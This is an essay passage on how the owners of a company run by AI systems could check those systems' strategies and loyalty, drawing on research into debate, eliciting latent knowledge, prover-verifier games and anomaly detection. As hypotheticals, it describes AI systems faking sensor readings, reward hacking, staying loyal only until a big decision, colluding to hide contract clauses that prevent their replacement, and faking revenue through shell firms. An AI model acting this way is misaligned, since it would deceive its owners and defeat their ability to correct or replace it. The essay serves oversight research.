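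Twenty-five winners of the Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics, made a broader complaint. In *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics*, published by Tao (2026), they declared that solving problems is "only a tool and proxy" for understanding. Solving a famous problem used to be a good proxy because it required new ideas that others could then learn. AI systems can now supply a solution without teaching people those ideas. Timothy Nguyen of Google DeepMind replied in *Two responses to “A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics”* (Proofs and Prompts, 2026) that standards of understanding have always changed, and that a machine's proof, like some human ones, may take many mathematicians to interpret. That work began quickly for the Riemann hypothesis. Twelve days after the release, *The Riemann Hypothesis for humans* (Holtz, 2026) gave a short derivation that builds on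 other people's simplifications but does not derive one of the bounds it needs.

The medallists' complaint also applies to the freight company's owners, even though they want profit more than insight and might happily accept a proof they couldn't read. Lean can confirm exactly what someone stated, but the mathematicians found that they had also wanted something else.

A business plan has no such checker. To prove that selling the depots will raise profits, somebody would have to write down assumptions about how shippers, landlords and rivals will behave, and the kernel would accept those assumptions without checking whether they are true. The AI systems could start from the database with the mislabelled column and derive a valid proof that cold storage will be very profitable.

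Owners can still ask for proofs about parts of a plan. A computer could confirm that, under the proposed leases, the company cannot run out of cash if tenants fill 60% of the refrigerated space and pay on time. The owners would then know which assumptions to investigate. But they would not learn whether the leases also made the AI systems hard to replace unless they had thought to ask for a proof about that too.

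### Designs that looked impossible

Physicists can't prove that an experiment will work either, but they can simulate it and then build it. In 2016 Mario Krenn and colleagues at the University of Vienna described Melvin, a program that designs experiments with light. Melvin arranges ordinary laboratory parts, such as beam splitters, holograms and crystals, more or less at random. It calculates the quantum state each arrangement would produce, keeps the arrangements that meet the researchers' goal, and removes unnecessary parts.

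One goal was to entangle three photons, each with three possible values instead of the usual two. Measurements on entangled photons are correlated in ways that classical physics cannot explain. The researchers had failed to find a design, but Melvin found one. In 2018 a Vienna team that included Krenn reported building it and producing the entangled state.

Another of Melvin's designs seemed so implausible that Krenn at first suspected a bug. It lined up several crystals so that photons from different crystals travelled along the same paths, leaving no way to tell which crystal a photon had come from. Krenn and colleagues recognized this as a more elaborate form of an idea from the early 1990s and published a general explanation in 2017. Dharna and colleagues cite that work as a case where people dismissed a machine's proposal as impossible before experiments validated it.

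Krenn and colleagues then applied the approach to gravitational waves, the tiny distortions of space that colliding black holes send out. Detectors measure these waves by comparing laser beams sent along arms several kilometres long. *Digital Discovery of interferometric Gravitational Wave Detectors* (2023) describes a search through possible arrangements of lasers, mirrors and other parts. The search found more than 50 designs that beat planned next-generation detectors in simulation. Rana Adhikari, a physicist who worked on the project, later said that the early designs looked like an alien mess, with no sense of symmetry. He and his colleagues needed months to work out that one of them sent the light around an extra ring, about three kilometres long, to reduce quantum noise. Russian physicists had developed the theory behind this decades earlier, but nobody had tried it in a detector.

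The evidence is stronger for Melvin's three-photon design, which worked on a laboratory bench, than for the detector designs, which have passed only a simulation. A full-size detector would be extremely expensive to build. The simulation is good evidence because the physics of light is well known. However, a program that searches many designs may find one that works only because of an error in the simulator, and only a physical test would expose that error.

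Business simulators have much weaker foundations. The owners could replay the cold-storage plan against ten years of recorded rents and fuel prices, but those records do not show how rivals would have reacted to the sale. Testing many plans against the same records makes the results even less reliable. If the AI systems try 200 worthless plans, and each has a 5% chance of looking good by luck, about ten will pass. Owners should ask how many plans the systems tried and hold back some records for a final test of the chosen plan.

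### Predictions in advance

The owners cannot simulate the market well, so they have to test the plan in the market itself. They can do this without understanding the plan if the AI systems first commit to predictions that would probably be wrong if the plan were mistaken.

Suppose the systems want to sell because they expect at least three of the company's five largest shippers to leave within six months. The owners judge that this has an 80% chance of happening if the plan is sound and a 10% chance if it rests on a mistake. If the shippers leave, the odds that the plan is sound go up by a factor of

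0.8 / 0.1 = 8

Owners who had put the chance of a sound plan at 30% should raise it to about 77%. If the shippers stay, the factor is 0.2 / 0.9, and the owners should lower their estimate to about 9%. They would learn almost nothing from a prediction that fuel prices will change over the year, because it would probably come true whether or not the plan is sound.

The systems must not be able to cause the outcome they predict. An AI-run company could drive its shippers away by raising their rates or delivering late. The owners would have to hold service and prices steady for those five customers, or choose a prediction about something outside the company's control, such as rents at warehouses it neither owns nor uses. The owners could leave the predictions in a sealed file with an outside accountant, which would keep the plan secret and prevent anyone from changing the predictions later.

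### Small trials and early losses

The owners could combine the predictions with a small version of the plan, selling two depots and leasing a modest amount of refrigerated space. They would agree on terms like these before the sale:

| Deadline | Prediction | What ends the trial |
|---|---|---|
| Month 6 | At least three of the five largest shippers give notice | None gives notice |
| Month 12 | Cold-storage rents in the region rise by 15% | Rents fall |
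| Month 18 | Outside tenants fill 70% of the leased space | Tenants fill less than 40% |
| Any time | Losses stay below $1 million | Losses reach $1.5 million |

Short leases or an option to buy the two depots back at a fixed price would make the trial easier to reverse. Both cost money, but the owners would know the cost in advance.

Unfortunately, the trial may ruin the plan, which depends on selling while buyers still value the depots on last year's earnings. Once the shippers give notice, the owners have good evidence that the systems were right, but the notice also lowers what buyers will pay for the remaining depots. Other plans work only on a large scale. A small block of refrigerated space might lose money even if a network covering a whole region would attract national grocers, so a failed trial would not show that the full plan was bad.

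Good plans can also lose money for a long time. Suppose the full plan costs $3 million a year for three years, while the company converts buildings and finds tenants, and earns $5 million a year after that. The running totals at the end of each year, in millions of dollars, are

−3, −6, −9, −4, +1

The plan shows an overall loss at each of the first four annual reviews. Owners who stop at a total loss of $5 million will end it during the second year and never see the profits. Diplodocus, the Diplomacy program, gave up its homeland while playing as England and finished in an extremely strong position. It would also have failed any review held halfway through the game.

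Owners could instead compare the plan's results with its forecast and stop only if it does worse than predicted. A loss of $6 million after two years would then be acceptable, because the systems had predicted it. But a worthless plan that loses $3 million a year forever could come with the same forecast, and the two plans' accounts would look the same for three years. Owners need an early sign that differs between the two, such as signed contracts with future tenants. Some good plans have no such sign because their whole value depends on one late event, so owners who insist on early evidence will have to give those plans up.

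Owners who end a plan at its first missed milestone will end many sound plans because of bad luck. If a sound plan has an 80% chance of meeting each of six independent milestones, it has only a 26% chance of meeting them all (0.8⁶), so this rule would end about three quarters of sound plans. If the owners instead require at least four of the six, a sound plan passes 90% of the time, and a bad plan with a 40% chance at each milestone passes 18% of the time. But they would have to wait until most of the deadlines had passed, and a bad plan would be losing money in the meantime.

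### How long a track record takes

Owners who can't test a particular plan may rely on the AI systems' track record instead. Goldman thought track records might be the best evidence a layperson has about an expert, but that evidence accumulates very slowly when the expert is only slightly better than chance.

Suppose each strategic decision turns out either right or wrong. A coin-flipper is right 50% of the time, and a mildly skilled strategist 55%. The owners want a test that passes a coin-flipper only 5% of the time and passes the strategist 80% of the time. The standard approximation for the number of independent decisions they need is

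n = [(1.645 × √(0.5 × 0.5) + 0.842 × √(0.55 × 0.45)) / (0.55 − 0.5)]²

The numbers 1.645 and 0.842 are the normal distribution's values for the 5% and the 80%. The square roots measure how much luck affects a single decision, and the bottom of the fraction is the difference in skill that the owners are trying to detect. The test needs about 617 decisions, and the strategist would have to get about 330 of them right. At four major decisions a year, the test would take about 154 years.

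Greater skill shortens the wait considerably:

| Share of decisions right | Decisions needed | Years at four a year |
|---|---|---|
| 55% | 617 | 154 |
| 60% | 153 | 38 |
| 70% | 37 | 9 |

A clearly superhuman strategist could therefore build a track record within a decade, if people could agree on which decisions were right. But few companies will keep the same AI model for that long, and the old model's record may not apply to a new one.

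Owners could collect evidence faster by pooling the records of many companies that use the same model. If 100 companies each made four decisions a year, they would reach 617 in about 18 months. But the decisions would not be independent, because the same model would often make the same bet in the same economy. Suppose the results of any two companies' decisions in the same quarter have a correlation of 0.1. Then 100 decisions carry only as much information as

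100 / (1 + 99 × 0.1) ≈ 9

independent ones, and the wait goes back up to about 17 years.

Counting right and wrong decisions also ignores how much each one gains or loses. Imagine a system whose decisions earn $1 million 95% of the time and lose $30 million the other 5%. Each decision loses $550,000 on average. Yet if the system makes four decisions a year, it has a 54% chance (0.95¹²) of going three years without a loss, and its owners would then probably consider it a great success.

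Looking for the very best record can fail as a way to find skill, as Jerker Denrell and Chengwei Liu (2012) show in *Top performers are not the most impressive when extreme performance indicates unreliability*. In one of their models, each success makes the next one more likely, more so for some players than for others. The longest winning streaks then come mostly from players whose early luck greatly raised their chances of further success. Players with somewhat less spectacular results can be more skilled on average, because their results depend more on ability.

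Differences in risk can have the same effect. Suppose 1,000 able managers earn an average return of 10% a year with a standard deviation of 5 percentage points, while 1,000 weaker managers gamble and earn an average of 5% with a standard deviation of 20 points. If returns follow a normal distribution, about 40 of the gamblers will earn more than 40% in a given year, and almost certainly none of the able managers will. An owner who hired the manager with the highest return would pick a gambler. The same could happen to owners who test many AI systems for a year and keep the one that made the most money, so they should also look at how much each system risked.

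### The diamond and the camera

So far, we have assumed that the owners can see the results. In practice, they rely on invoices, occupancy reports and bank balances, all of which an AI-run company may influence. In *Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2021), Paul Christiano, Ajeya Cotra and Mark Xu use a vault to illustrate this problem.

An AI system operates a vault's machinery to protect a diamond, and the owners watch through a camera. The system predicts what the camera would show after each of many possible sequences of actions, then chooses a sequence whose predicted video would convince the owners that the diamond is safe. Some of these sequences keep thieves out, but others let a thief take the diamond and put a picture of it in front of the lens. The video looks the same in both cases, so the owners rate both equally highly. The machinery is too complicated for them to tell from the actions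 which kind they are getting.

More cameras or a scale under the diamond would make tampering harder. But a more capable system can consider more sequences of actions, including some that fool every sensor at once. If the owners train the system on what the sensors show, they reward successful tampering as much as successful protection. MONA is meant to prevent this kind of reward hacking by not basing approval on results.

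To predict the video accurately, the system may have to represent the theft in its internal calculations. The owners could therefore train it to answer the question "Is the diamond still there?", rewarding it whenever its answer matches what they know to be true. Christiano, Cotra and Xu point out that this training could produce a system that reports what its calculations represent, or one that predicts what a person watching the video would believe. Both give the same answers whenever the owners' beliefs are correct, so the rewards do not favor the honest one. They differ when the camera is wrong, which is when the owners need help.

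Volkswagen, a human organization, did something similar to the vault thought experiment with car exhaust. In September 2015 the US Environmental Protection Agency announced that the company had fitted diesel cars with software that recognized an official emissions test and turned the pollution controls fully on. In ordinary driving, the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides. The official laboratory measured the exhaust correctly every time. The discrepancy came to light because researchers at West Virginia University had driven some of the cars on the road with portable instruments on board.

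The freight company could mislead its owners without forging any documents. Suppose the AI systems pay a consulting firm $2 million. That firm passes $1.8 million to a second firm, which uses the money to rent refrigerated space from the freight company. The lease is real and the tenant pays on time. An accountant who compares the invoices with the bank statements will find that they match, and the month-18 prediction about tenants will come true. To discover the trick, someone would have to trace who owns the two firms, or visit the warehouse and find it empty.

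The owners can learn from the mathematicians, who checked the Riemann proof on an inert copy that nothing in the original files could affect. The owners could likewise get statements directly from the bank, choose their own inspectors, and send them to warehouses on dates hidden from the AI systems. They should also prefer results that are expensive to fake. Cash that the owners withdraw and keep is better evidence than reported profit, although a company can fund even that for a while by borrowing or selling what it owns. Selling the depots, for example, would raise a lot of cash.

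### Good results from a disloyal organization

Even honest measurements may reveal little about loyalty, because disloyal AI systems may perform well for as long as they are on trial, like the schemers who apply to work for the eight-year-old in Cotra's analogy.

Suppose the owners initially think there is an 80% chance that the systems are loyal. They put the chance that the systems are disloyal and will soon show it at 10%, and the chance that the systems are disloyal but will wait at another 10%. Several good years rule out the impatient kind, and the chance of loyalty rises to

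80 / (80 + 10) ≈ 89%

The owners' confidence that the systems are loyal then levels off at 89%. Another decade of profits wouldn't raise it, because patient disloyal systems would produce the same results as loyal ones. The remaining 11% chance of disloyalty would matter most when the systems proposed something large enough for disloyal systems to have waited for.

The sale of the depots could be the first such proposal. A trial with two depots would not rule this out, because patient systems would run the trial honestly to get the rest. But the owners can make waiting less worthwhile by never letting one decision put the whole company at risk. They could cap the value of any single sale and keep the right to replace the systems after each one, as long as no contract the systems have already signed makes this too expensive.

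## Checking a strategy through argument, teaching and inspection

The owners can't judge the plan by its results until they have sold at least some of the depots, and they would rather examine it before anyone signs. They don't understand the plan, but they may not need to understand all of it if another AI system can lead them to the point it depends on.

### How a debate works

*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposes that two equally capable AI systems argue before a human judge. Each gives its answer, they take turns making short statements, and the judge picks whichever gave the most true and useful information. Only one can win, so each has a reason to expose the other's mistakes. Similarly, a novice at Go can't tell whether a superhuman program's move is good, but a second copy of the program can play its best reply, the first copy can answer that, and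 so on until the game ends. The novice then only has to count the score.

In the freight company, one AI system might propose selling the depots because cold storage will earn more. A critic replies that the demand forecast is ten times too high. The proposer defends the forecast by citing the market database, and the critic answers that a column labelled as pallets counts boxes. The owners can settle that by calling the firm that supplied the data, without having to learn how to forecast demand.

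A debate this short can be informative because the critic chooses which part of the strategy to attack. If a capable critic's best objection fails, the owners have some evidence that the parts nobody discussed are sound too.

Suppose, for example, that a system misreports how many prime numbers there are below a billion. A critic who knows the right total asks for separate totals for the lower and upper halves of the range. At least one of those must also be wrong, so the critic picks that half and asks again. After about 30 halvings, the system and the critic disagree about a single number, and the judge checks whether it is prime. The judge can therefore catch a mistake in a calculation far too long to repeat by hand by doing only some addition and one simple test.

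Irving and colleagues prove that if both debaters play perfectly, a judge limited to quick calculations can settle any problem a computer could solve with a modest amount of memory, however long it took. Most computer scientists believe this class of problems is much larger than NP, the problems whose solutions a computer can check quickly without a debate. Because real debaters are imperfect and real judges are human, the method depends on the claim that in a debate "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie." Irving and colleagues regard that as a question for experiments. In their own small experiment, the judge was a program that had to identify a handwritten digit from six pixels. Its accuracy rose from 59.4% to 88.9% when debaters chose the pixels.

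### Judges who lack information and judges who lack skill

*Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) reports the best-known results with human judges. Two language models debated a question about a science-fiction story that the judges could not read, one arguing for the right answer and the other for a wrong one. The models could quote the story, and software marked the genuine quotations. For comparison, some judges instead questioned a single model, which argued for the wrong answer half the time.

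| Help the judge received | Human judges correct | Language-model judges correct |
|---|---|---|
| None | 60% | 48% |
| A single adviser | 78% | 54% |
| A debate | 88% | 76% |

The researchers also made the arguments more persuasive by generating several and keeping the most convincing. This made judges more accurate when they heard a debate but less accurate when they heard only one adviser. Owners who listen only to the system that proposed the sale may therefore judge it less accurately as that system becomes more persuasive.

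These judges lacked information that a genuine quotation could supply, whereas the freight company's owners have all the documents and still can't evaluate the plan. Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024), in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, studied this harder situation by adding mathematics, science and logic tasks in which a weaker model judged stronger ones but could see everything they saw. Debate still beat a single adviser, but it had little or no advantage over letting the judge answer alone.

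The debates did make judges better at noticing when a stronger model had chosen the wrong answer. When a single adviser chose which side to argue, judges were about equally convinced whether the adviser was right or wrong. Adding a critic reduced their trust in wrong answers a lot and in right answers somewhat. Owners who add a critic should therefore expect to reject more bad plans and a few more good ones.

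*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) offers an explanation for the mixed results. The study tested five pairs of models on programming problems and visual puzzles, and a critic helped in three. In those three, the critic was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, and the judge checked the critic's claims. As a result, the judge accepted wrong answers 7 to 10 percentage points less often. In the other two pairs, the critic was no better than the judge, and the judge checked much less once it had a critique. Five pairs are too few to show which condition matters more. The study also found that a single critique helped nearly as much as a longer debate, so the owners could start by asking for one written objection and checking it themselves.

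People may be harder to help than these experiments suggest. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) asked 507 people about unfamiliar technology, such as mirror life, a hypothetical form of life built from mirror-image molecules. About half started with a mistaken general belief about the topic. Reading a debate raised accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%, while a single adviser made no significant difference. Random guessing between the two possible answers would have scored 50%, so the debates corrected some false beliefs but did not make people reliable judges. Combining several people's judgments in a weighted vote did better, raising accuracy from 45.8% to 65.3%. Among AI judges, GPT-5.2 improved from 84.9% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to about 79%, though that fall could be chance.

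*AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (2026) points out that exposing a flaw is useful only if the judge recognizes it as one. People who know little about a subject may not. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026) found that language models could persuade unsure people of false claims as easily as true ones. False claims did relatively worse only with people already confident of the truth. The study tested conversations with one AI system rather than debates, but most owners would be similarly unsure about cold storage.

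### Training with a critic

Irving and colleagues meant debate mainly as a way to train AI systems. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026) tested that use by training a Gemini model on mathematics problems and rewarding it whenever a weaker model judged its answer correct. When the judge worked without a critic, the model learned to write wrong solutions that the judge accepted, so its reward rose while its accuracy fell. Adding the same model as a critic kept the judge reliable for much longer.

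The best accuracy was 74.7% with a critic and 72.6% without one. Training on the true answers reached 77.3%, so the critic closed nearly half the gap. Accuracy also stayed near its peak, which is more useful because developers who don't know the right answers can't see when accuracy starts to fall, so they can't stop training at the right moment.

The critic can also do harm. In early trials with no word limit, it wrote longer and longer objections and won almost every time, because the judge was biased toward long arguments. A freight company with a critic like that would reject almost every novel strategy. Limiting critiques to 150 words fixed the problem, but it leaves little room to explain a subtle flaw in a complicated plan.

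Debate mostly helps owners judge whether a strategy is wise, but it can also turn up evidence about loyalty. A critic could point out that the storage contracts make the present AI systems expensive to replace, and the owners could read the clause themselves. This fails if both debaters picked up the same unwanted goal in training, since both would then have a reason not to mention the clause. The danger is greater when the systems cooperate. In *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026), two advisers work through their differences instead of trying to win. This raised the weakest judge's accuracy by an average of 6.3% compared with debate, but lowered that of stronger judges. Owners might find an agreed report easier to follow, but it would be worthless if the two systems had agreed to hide something.

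### When the gap in ability grows

The owners also need to know whether debate will keep working as AI systems improve. Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, treat oversight as a game between a guard and a usually stronger opponent that tries to get past it. They give each player an Elo rating, as in chess. The guard's chance of winning is

p = 1 / (1 + 10^((H − G) / 400))

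where G is the guard's rating at that game and H is the opponent's. With equal ratings, the guard wins half the time. If the opponent is 400 points ahead, the guard wins about 9% of the time.

A model's rating at a particular game may rise faster or slower than its general ability. In most of the debate tests, more capable judges did better, while more capable debaters were hardly any better at misleading them, which is encouraging for debate. In another game, the opponent hid a malicious function in a computer program and the guard looked for it. General ability helped the opponent more than the guard in that game, mainly because weaker models often failed to write a hidden function that worked.

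Engels and colleagues then estimated how likely a chain of checks is to succeed when a trusted model checks a somewhat stronger one, which then checks a stronger one still. The chain succeeds only if every check does, so five checks with a 90% chance each, for example, would all succeed only 59% of the time (0.9⁵). The table gives their estimates for a total gap of 400 points in general ability. With a gap that large, people comparing the two models' answers would prefer the stronger model's about ten times in eleven.

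| Game | Estimated chance that oversight succeeds |
|---|---|
| Debate | 51.7% |
| Mafia, a party game in which players look for a secret killer | 13.5% |
| Finding malicious code | 10.0% |
| A simulated escape from an AI company | 9.4% |

The estimates fall further for stronger systems. They come from lines fitted to the results of role-playing games between models that are now old, so the exact figures are not very reliable. The differences between games are more informative, because they suggest that owners could gain a lot by choosing a form of checking that favors the checker. But the best result in the table is still only about 50%, and the debates assumed that the debaters would not work together against the judge.

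### Arguments too long for anyone to check

A debate can also fail when the critic is honest and knows the plan is bad. *Debate update*, by Barnes and Christiano, describes experiments in which people debated physics questions. Dishonest debaters could often build an argument with a fatal error that nobody could find. This is known as the obfuscated arguments problem.

They illustrate it with RSA-2048, a number more than 600 digits long that is the product of two primes. An honest debater says that it has prime factors and cites a mathematical test that shows this without finding them. The dishonest debater picks some number X and argues that RSA-2048 has no prime factor below X and none above X. One of these claims must be false, but an honest debater who could always tell which claim was false could find the factors, which is much harder than showing that they exist. So the honest debater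 can say only that there is a mistake somewhere, and the dishonest debater can say the same about the proof that the test works.

Barnes and Christiano doubt that this example would fool a judge, because the two arguments look so different. The arguments about physics were harder to tell apart. To build a dishonest one, a debater chooses a claim that would probably be true if their answer were right and has about an even chance of being true if it is wrong. They argue for the claim, use it to support their answer, and repeat this many times. By the end, the argument probably contains several false claims, but neither the debater nor the critic knows which ones.

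Suppose the case for selling the depots has 1,000 steps, and a single false step would ruin it. The owners start at even odds and check 50 steps at random. A sound case always passes. A case with one false step also passes 95% of the time, so after finding no mistakes the owners should raise their confidence from 50% to only

1 / (1 + 0.95) ≈ 51%

A loyal system may be unable to give a more convincing argument for its strategy. Barnes and Christiano point out that experts are often right to be 90% confident of something they could never prove step by step to a layperson, because their confidence comes from long experience. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* similarly argues that a calculation that is short for an AI system can become impossibly long when broken into steps a person can judge.

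### Putting probabilities on the steps

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) changes the rules so that the critic no longer has to find the flaw. One system, the prover, breaks its case into smaller claims, and the other, the estimator, gives each claim a probability of being true. The prover must then pick one of these probabilities and show that it is too high or too low. They repeat this with smaller and smaller claims until a person can judge one. If neither system can find a mistake, the estimator wins.

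Under these rules, a dishonest prover gains nothing by hiding an error so well that it can't find the error itself, because the estimator can give low probabilities to many of the claims and the prover won't know which of those probabilities is unreasonably low. Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that an honest estimator can win on average against a false case without much more computing power than its opponent.

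An honest prover can win only if its case is stable, meaning that small changes in the probabilities of its claims don't change the conclusion much. A case with 1,000 independent steps that must all be true is not stable. It has a 90% chance of being true if each step has a 99.99% chance, but only a 37% chance if each step has a 99.9% chance, and no human judge can tell those two step probabilities apart. A case that needs only six of ten independent conditions to hold is much more stable, since it hardly matters whether each condition has a 90% or an 89% chance.

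If the prover can't find a stable case, it loses even when it is right. The owners would be safe from false arguments but would have to turn down any good plan that depends on a long, delicate chain of reasoning. The freight company's AI systems would do better to offer several separate kinds of evidence for a coming shortage of cold storage, such as rents, building permits and grocers' orders, so that one wrong figure could not overturn the conclusion.

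The first version of the proof defined stability incorrectly, an error the researchers have since corrected. The result covers only idealized players and problems that they can break into smaller parts. It shows that an honest player can win in theory, but not that training would produce systems that play this way, or that many business plans have a stable case.

### Explanations that a weaker checker can follow

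Developers could also train AI systems to give explanations that are easier to check. In *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024) first trained a language model on grade-school mathematics problems, rewarding it only for right answers. It became very accurate, but its solutions grew long and eventually almost unintelligible. People had 45 seconds to judge each solution, and OpenAI's *prover verifier games improve legibility* reports that they made nearly twice as many mistakes on solutions from the heavily trained model as on those from a less trained one. Even simple problems can therefore have solutions that are right but hard to check.

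The researchers then added a much smaller model, called the verifier, and repeated the following steps:

1. Train the verifier to tell right solutions from wrong ones.
2. Train the large model in two roles. In the helpful role, it earns a reward for right solutions that convince the verifier. In the sneaky role, it earns a reward for wrong solutions that convince the verifier.
3. Add the new solutions to the verifier's training material.

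Over several rounds of training, the verifier became harder to fool. People also found the helpful solutions easier to judge, even though the training had used only a machine judge. The sneaky solutions became harder for people to judge because their flaws grew smaller and subtler. This kind of training can therefore teach a system to mislead as well as to explain itself clearly.

The helpful model became more accurate during training, but because it was also trained to be clear, it never became as accurate as the model trained only for right answers. Researchers call this loss the legibility tax. The method worked with a verifier that had a thousandth of the large model's computing power, but with a ten-thousandth, the training became unstable and the solutions were poor. If the owners are that far behind their AI systems, this training may not help them.

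Dividing the work between two models can reduce the legibility tax. In *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games*, Kim and Lee (2026) first train a solver purely for accuracy, then train a separate "translator" to rewrite its solutions in a form that a weaker system can check. The freight company could similarly keep its best planner and have another system explain the plans. But Kirchner and colleagues relied on problems with known answers, which corporate strategy doesn't have.

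Clear explanations help the owners judge whether a strategy is wise, but hardly help them judge whether the AI systems are loyal. Kirchner and colleagues note that a solution can be easy to check without describing how the model reached it. For example, the AI systems might choose cold storage because the contracts protect them from replacement, then give the owners a clear and correct explanation of why it will also be profitable.

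### Teaching a machine's ideas to experts

If some people learned to think about cold storage as the AI systems do, they could judge the plan themselves. Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023), in *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, tried this kind of teaching with AlphaZero, a program that taught itself superhuman chess. They looked for ideas in its activations, the network's internal numbers, rather than asking it to explain itself.

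The researchers represented each idea as a direction in the space of those numbers. They searched for simple directions that distinguished the lines of play AlphaZero preferred from those it rejected. They then discarded ideas that did not help another program choose AlphaZero's moves, and any they could describe equally well using the activations from human games. They made puzzles from positions that illustrated each remaining idea.

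Four of the world's strongest grandmasters first solved puzzles without help, then studied AlphaZero's solutions, and then solved new puzzles based on the same ideas.

| Grandmaster | Correct before studying | Correct after studying |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 42% |
| 2 | 33% | 58% |
| 3 | 25% | 42% |
| 4 | 38% | 44% |

In one puzzle, a grandmaster moved a bishop straight to a natural square. AlphaZero first used the bishop to provoke Black into advancing a pawn, then retreated it to that same square. The pawn's advance weakens Black's king, so this seemingly wasteful detour makes it possible for White to sacrifice the queen a few moves later. The grandmaster called AlphaZero's move clever after seeing the analysis. They had solved none of the four puzzles on this idea before studying it, and solved two of four new ones afterward.

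All four players improved, but each attempted only 12 or 16 puzzles before studying and the same number afterward, and the fourth grandmaster's gain was a single puzzle. The study had no comparison group that practised without AlphaZero's solutions, and the later puzzles may have been easier. Answers counted as correct only if they matched AlphaZero's, so the scores measure how well the players learned to agree with it. The experiment is good evidence that people can learn some superhuman ideas, but it can't show how many of AlphaZero's ideas they could learn.

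The owners would probably have to hire specialists, since Schut and colleagues taught some of the best chess players alive. They would also need many practice cases. A chess program can analyze as many positions as researchers want, while the freight company would have to rely on simulated markets or on thousands of smaller decisions about leases and prices. If buyers will soon notice that the depots are losing customers, the company may not have time for lessons.

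When teaching works, it is a better way than debate to check whether a strategy is wise, because the specialists can also judge later plans and say when the idea would fail. It helps a little in checking loyalty too, since specialists who can predict most of the systems' decisions would notice one that didn't fit what they had learned. But that decision might only reflect an idea they hadn't learned yet.

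### Looking inside the system

Inspecting the calculations that produced the plan would give the most direct evidence about loyalty. The AlphaZero study shows part of what such an inspection can establish. A network may contain information it never uses, so Schut and colleagues also tested their method on known chess themes. When they pushed AlphaZero's activations in the direction that represented a theme, the program solved more puzzles on that theme, which is evidence that the idea affects what it does.

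Mechanistic anomaly detection applies inspection to the problem of monitoring. Behavioral anomaly detection asks whether a decision is unusual, while the mechanistic kind asks whether the system made it for unusual reasons. In the freight company, it would work roughly like this:

1. Collect past decisions that the owners have checked and trust.
2. Record the systems' activations as they made those decisions, and learn what is normal.
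3. Compare the activations behind each new decision with that record, and flag the decision if they differ too much.

Suppose forecasts of high profit are normally based on rents, fuel and customers. If a new forecast is based instead on which payments the accountants are likely to trace, the detector should flag it, even if the forecast itself looks ordinary. In the vault example, a detector might likewise flag a prediction of the usual video of the diamond if the system made it for an unusual reason, such as a picture in front of the lens.

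In practice, the method is still unreliable. In *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*, Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025) tested many detectors on models that other researchers had deliberately trained to behave differently in certain contexts. Some detectors separated normal from abnormal cases very well on some tasks, but none worked across all the models and tasks. They concluded that the method may be useful when little is at stake but probably needs further advances before anyone relies on it for important decisions, which would include selling a company's best depots.

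Even with better detectors, a loyal company could be flagged for being inventive, because a novel strategy may need reasoning that the systems have never used before. The method penalizes competence less only if new plans mostly combine familiar kinds of reasoning. As with any baseline, if the trusted record included disloyal decisions, disloyal reasons would count as normal.

Researchers also can't infer a system's motive just from finding an idea inside it. They might find that the AI systems represented how hard the storage contracts would make it to replace those systems. A loyal system would represent this too if it had read the contracts carefully and meant to warn the owners. A better test would be to suppress that representation and have the systems make the decision again. If they no longer favored cold storage although the expected profit was unchanged, the owners would have strong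 evidence that the plan was partly for the systems' own benefit.

If the systems still chose cold storage, the owners would have learned less. The researchers might have suppressed the wrong thing, or the systems might represent the goal in a form the method can't detect. Schut and colleagues, for example, assume that each idea corresponds to a single direction, and accept that they may miss ideas that don't. The systems might also have another unwanted goal that nobody thought to look for. The owners could therefore reasonably stop the sale because of what an inspection found, but they shouldn't approve it just because an inspection found nothing.
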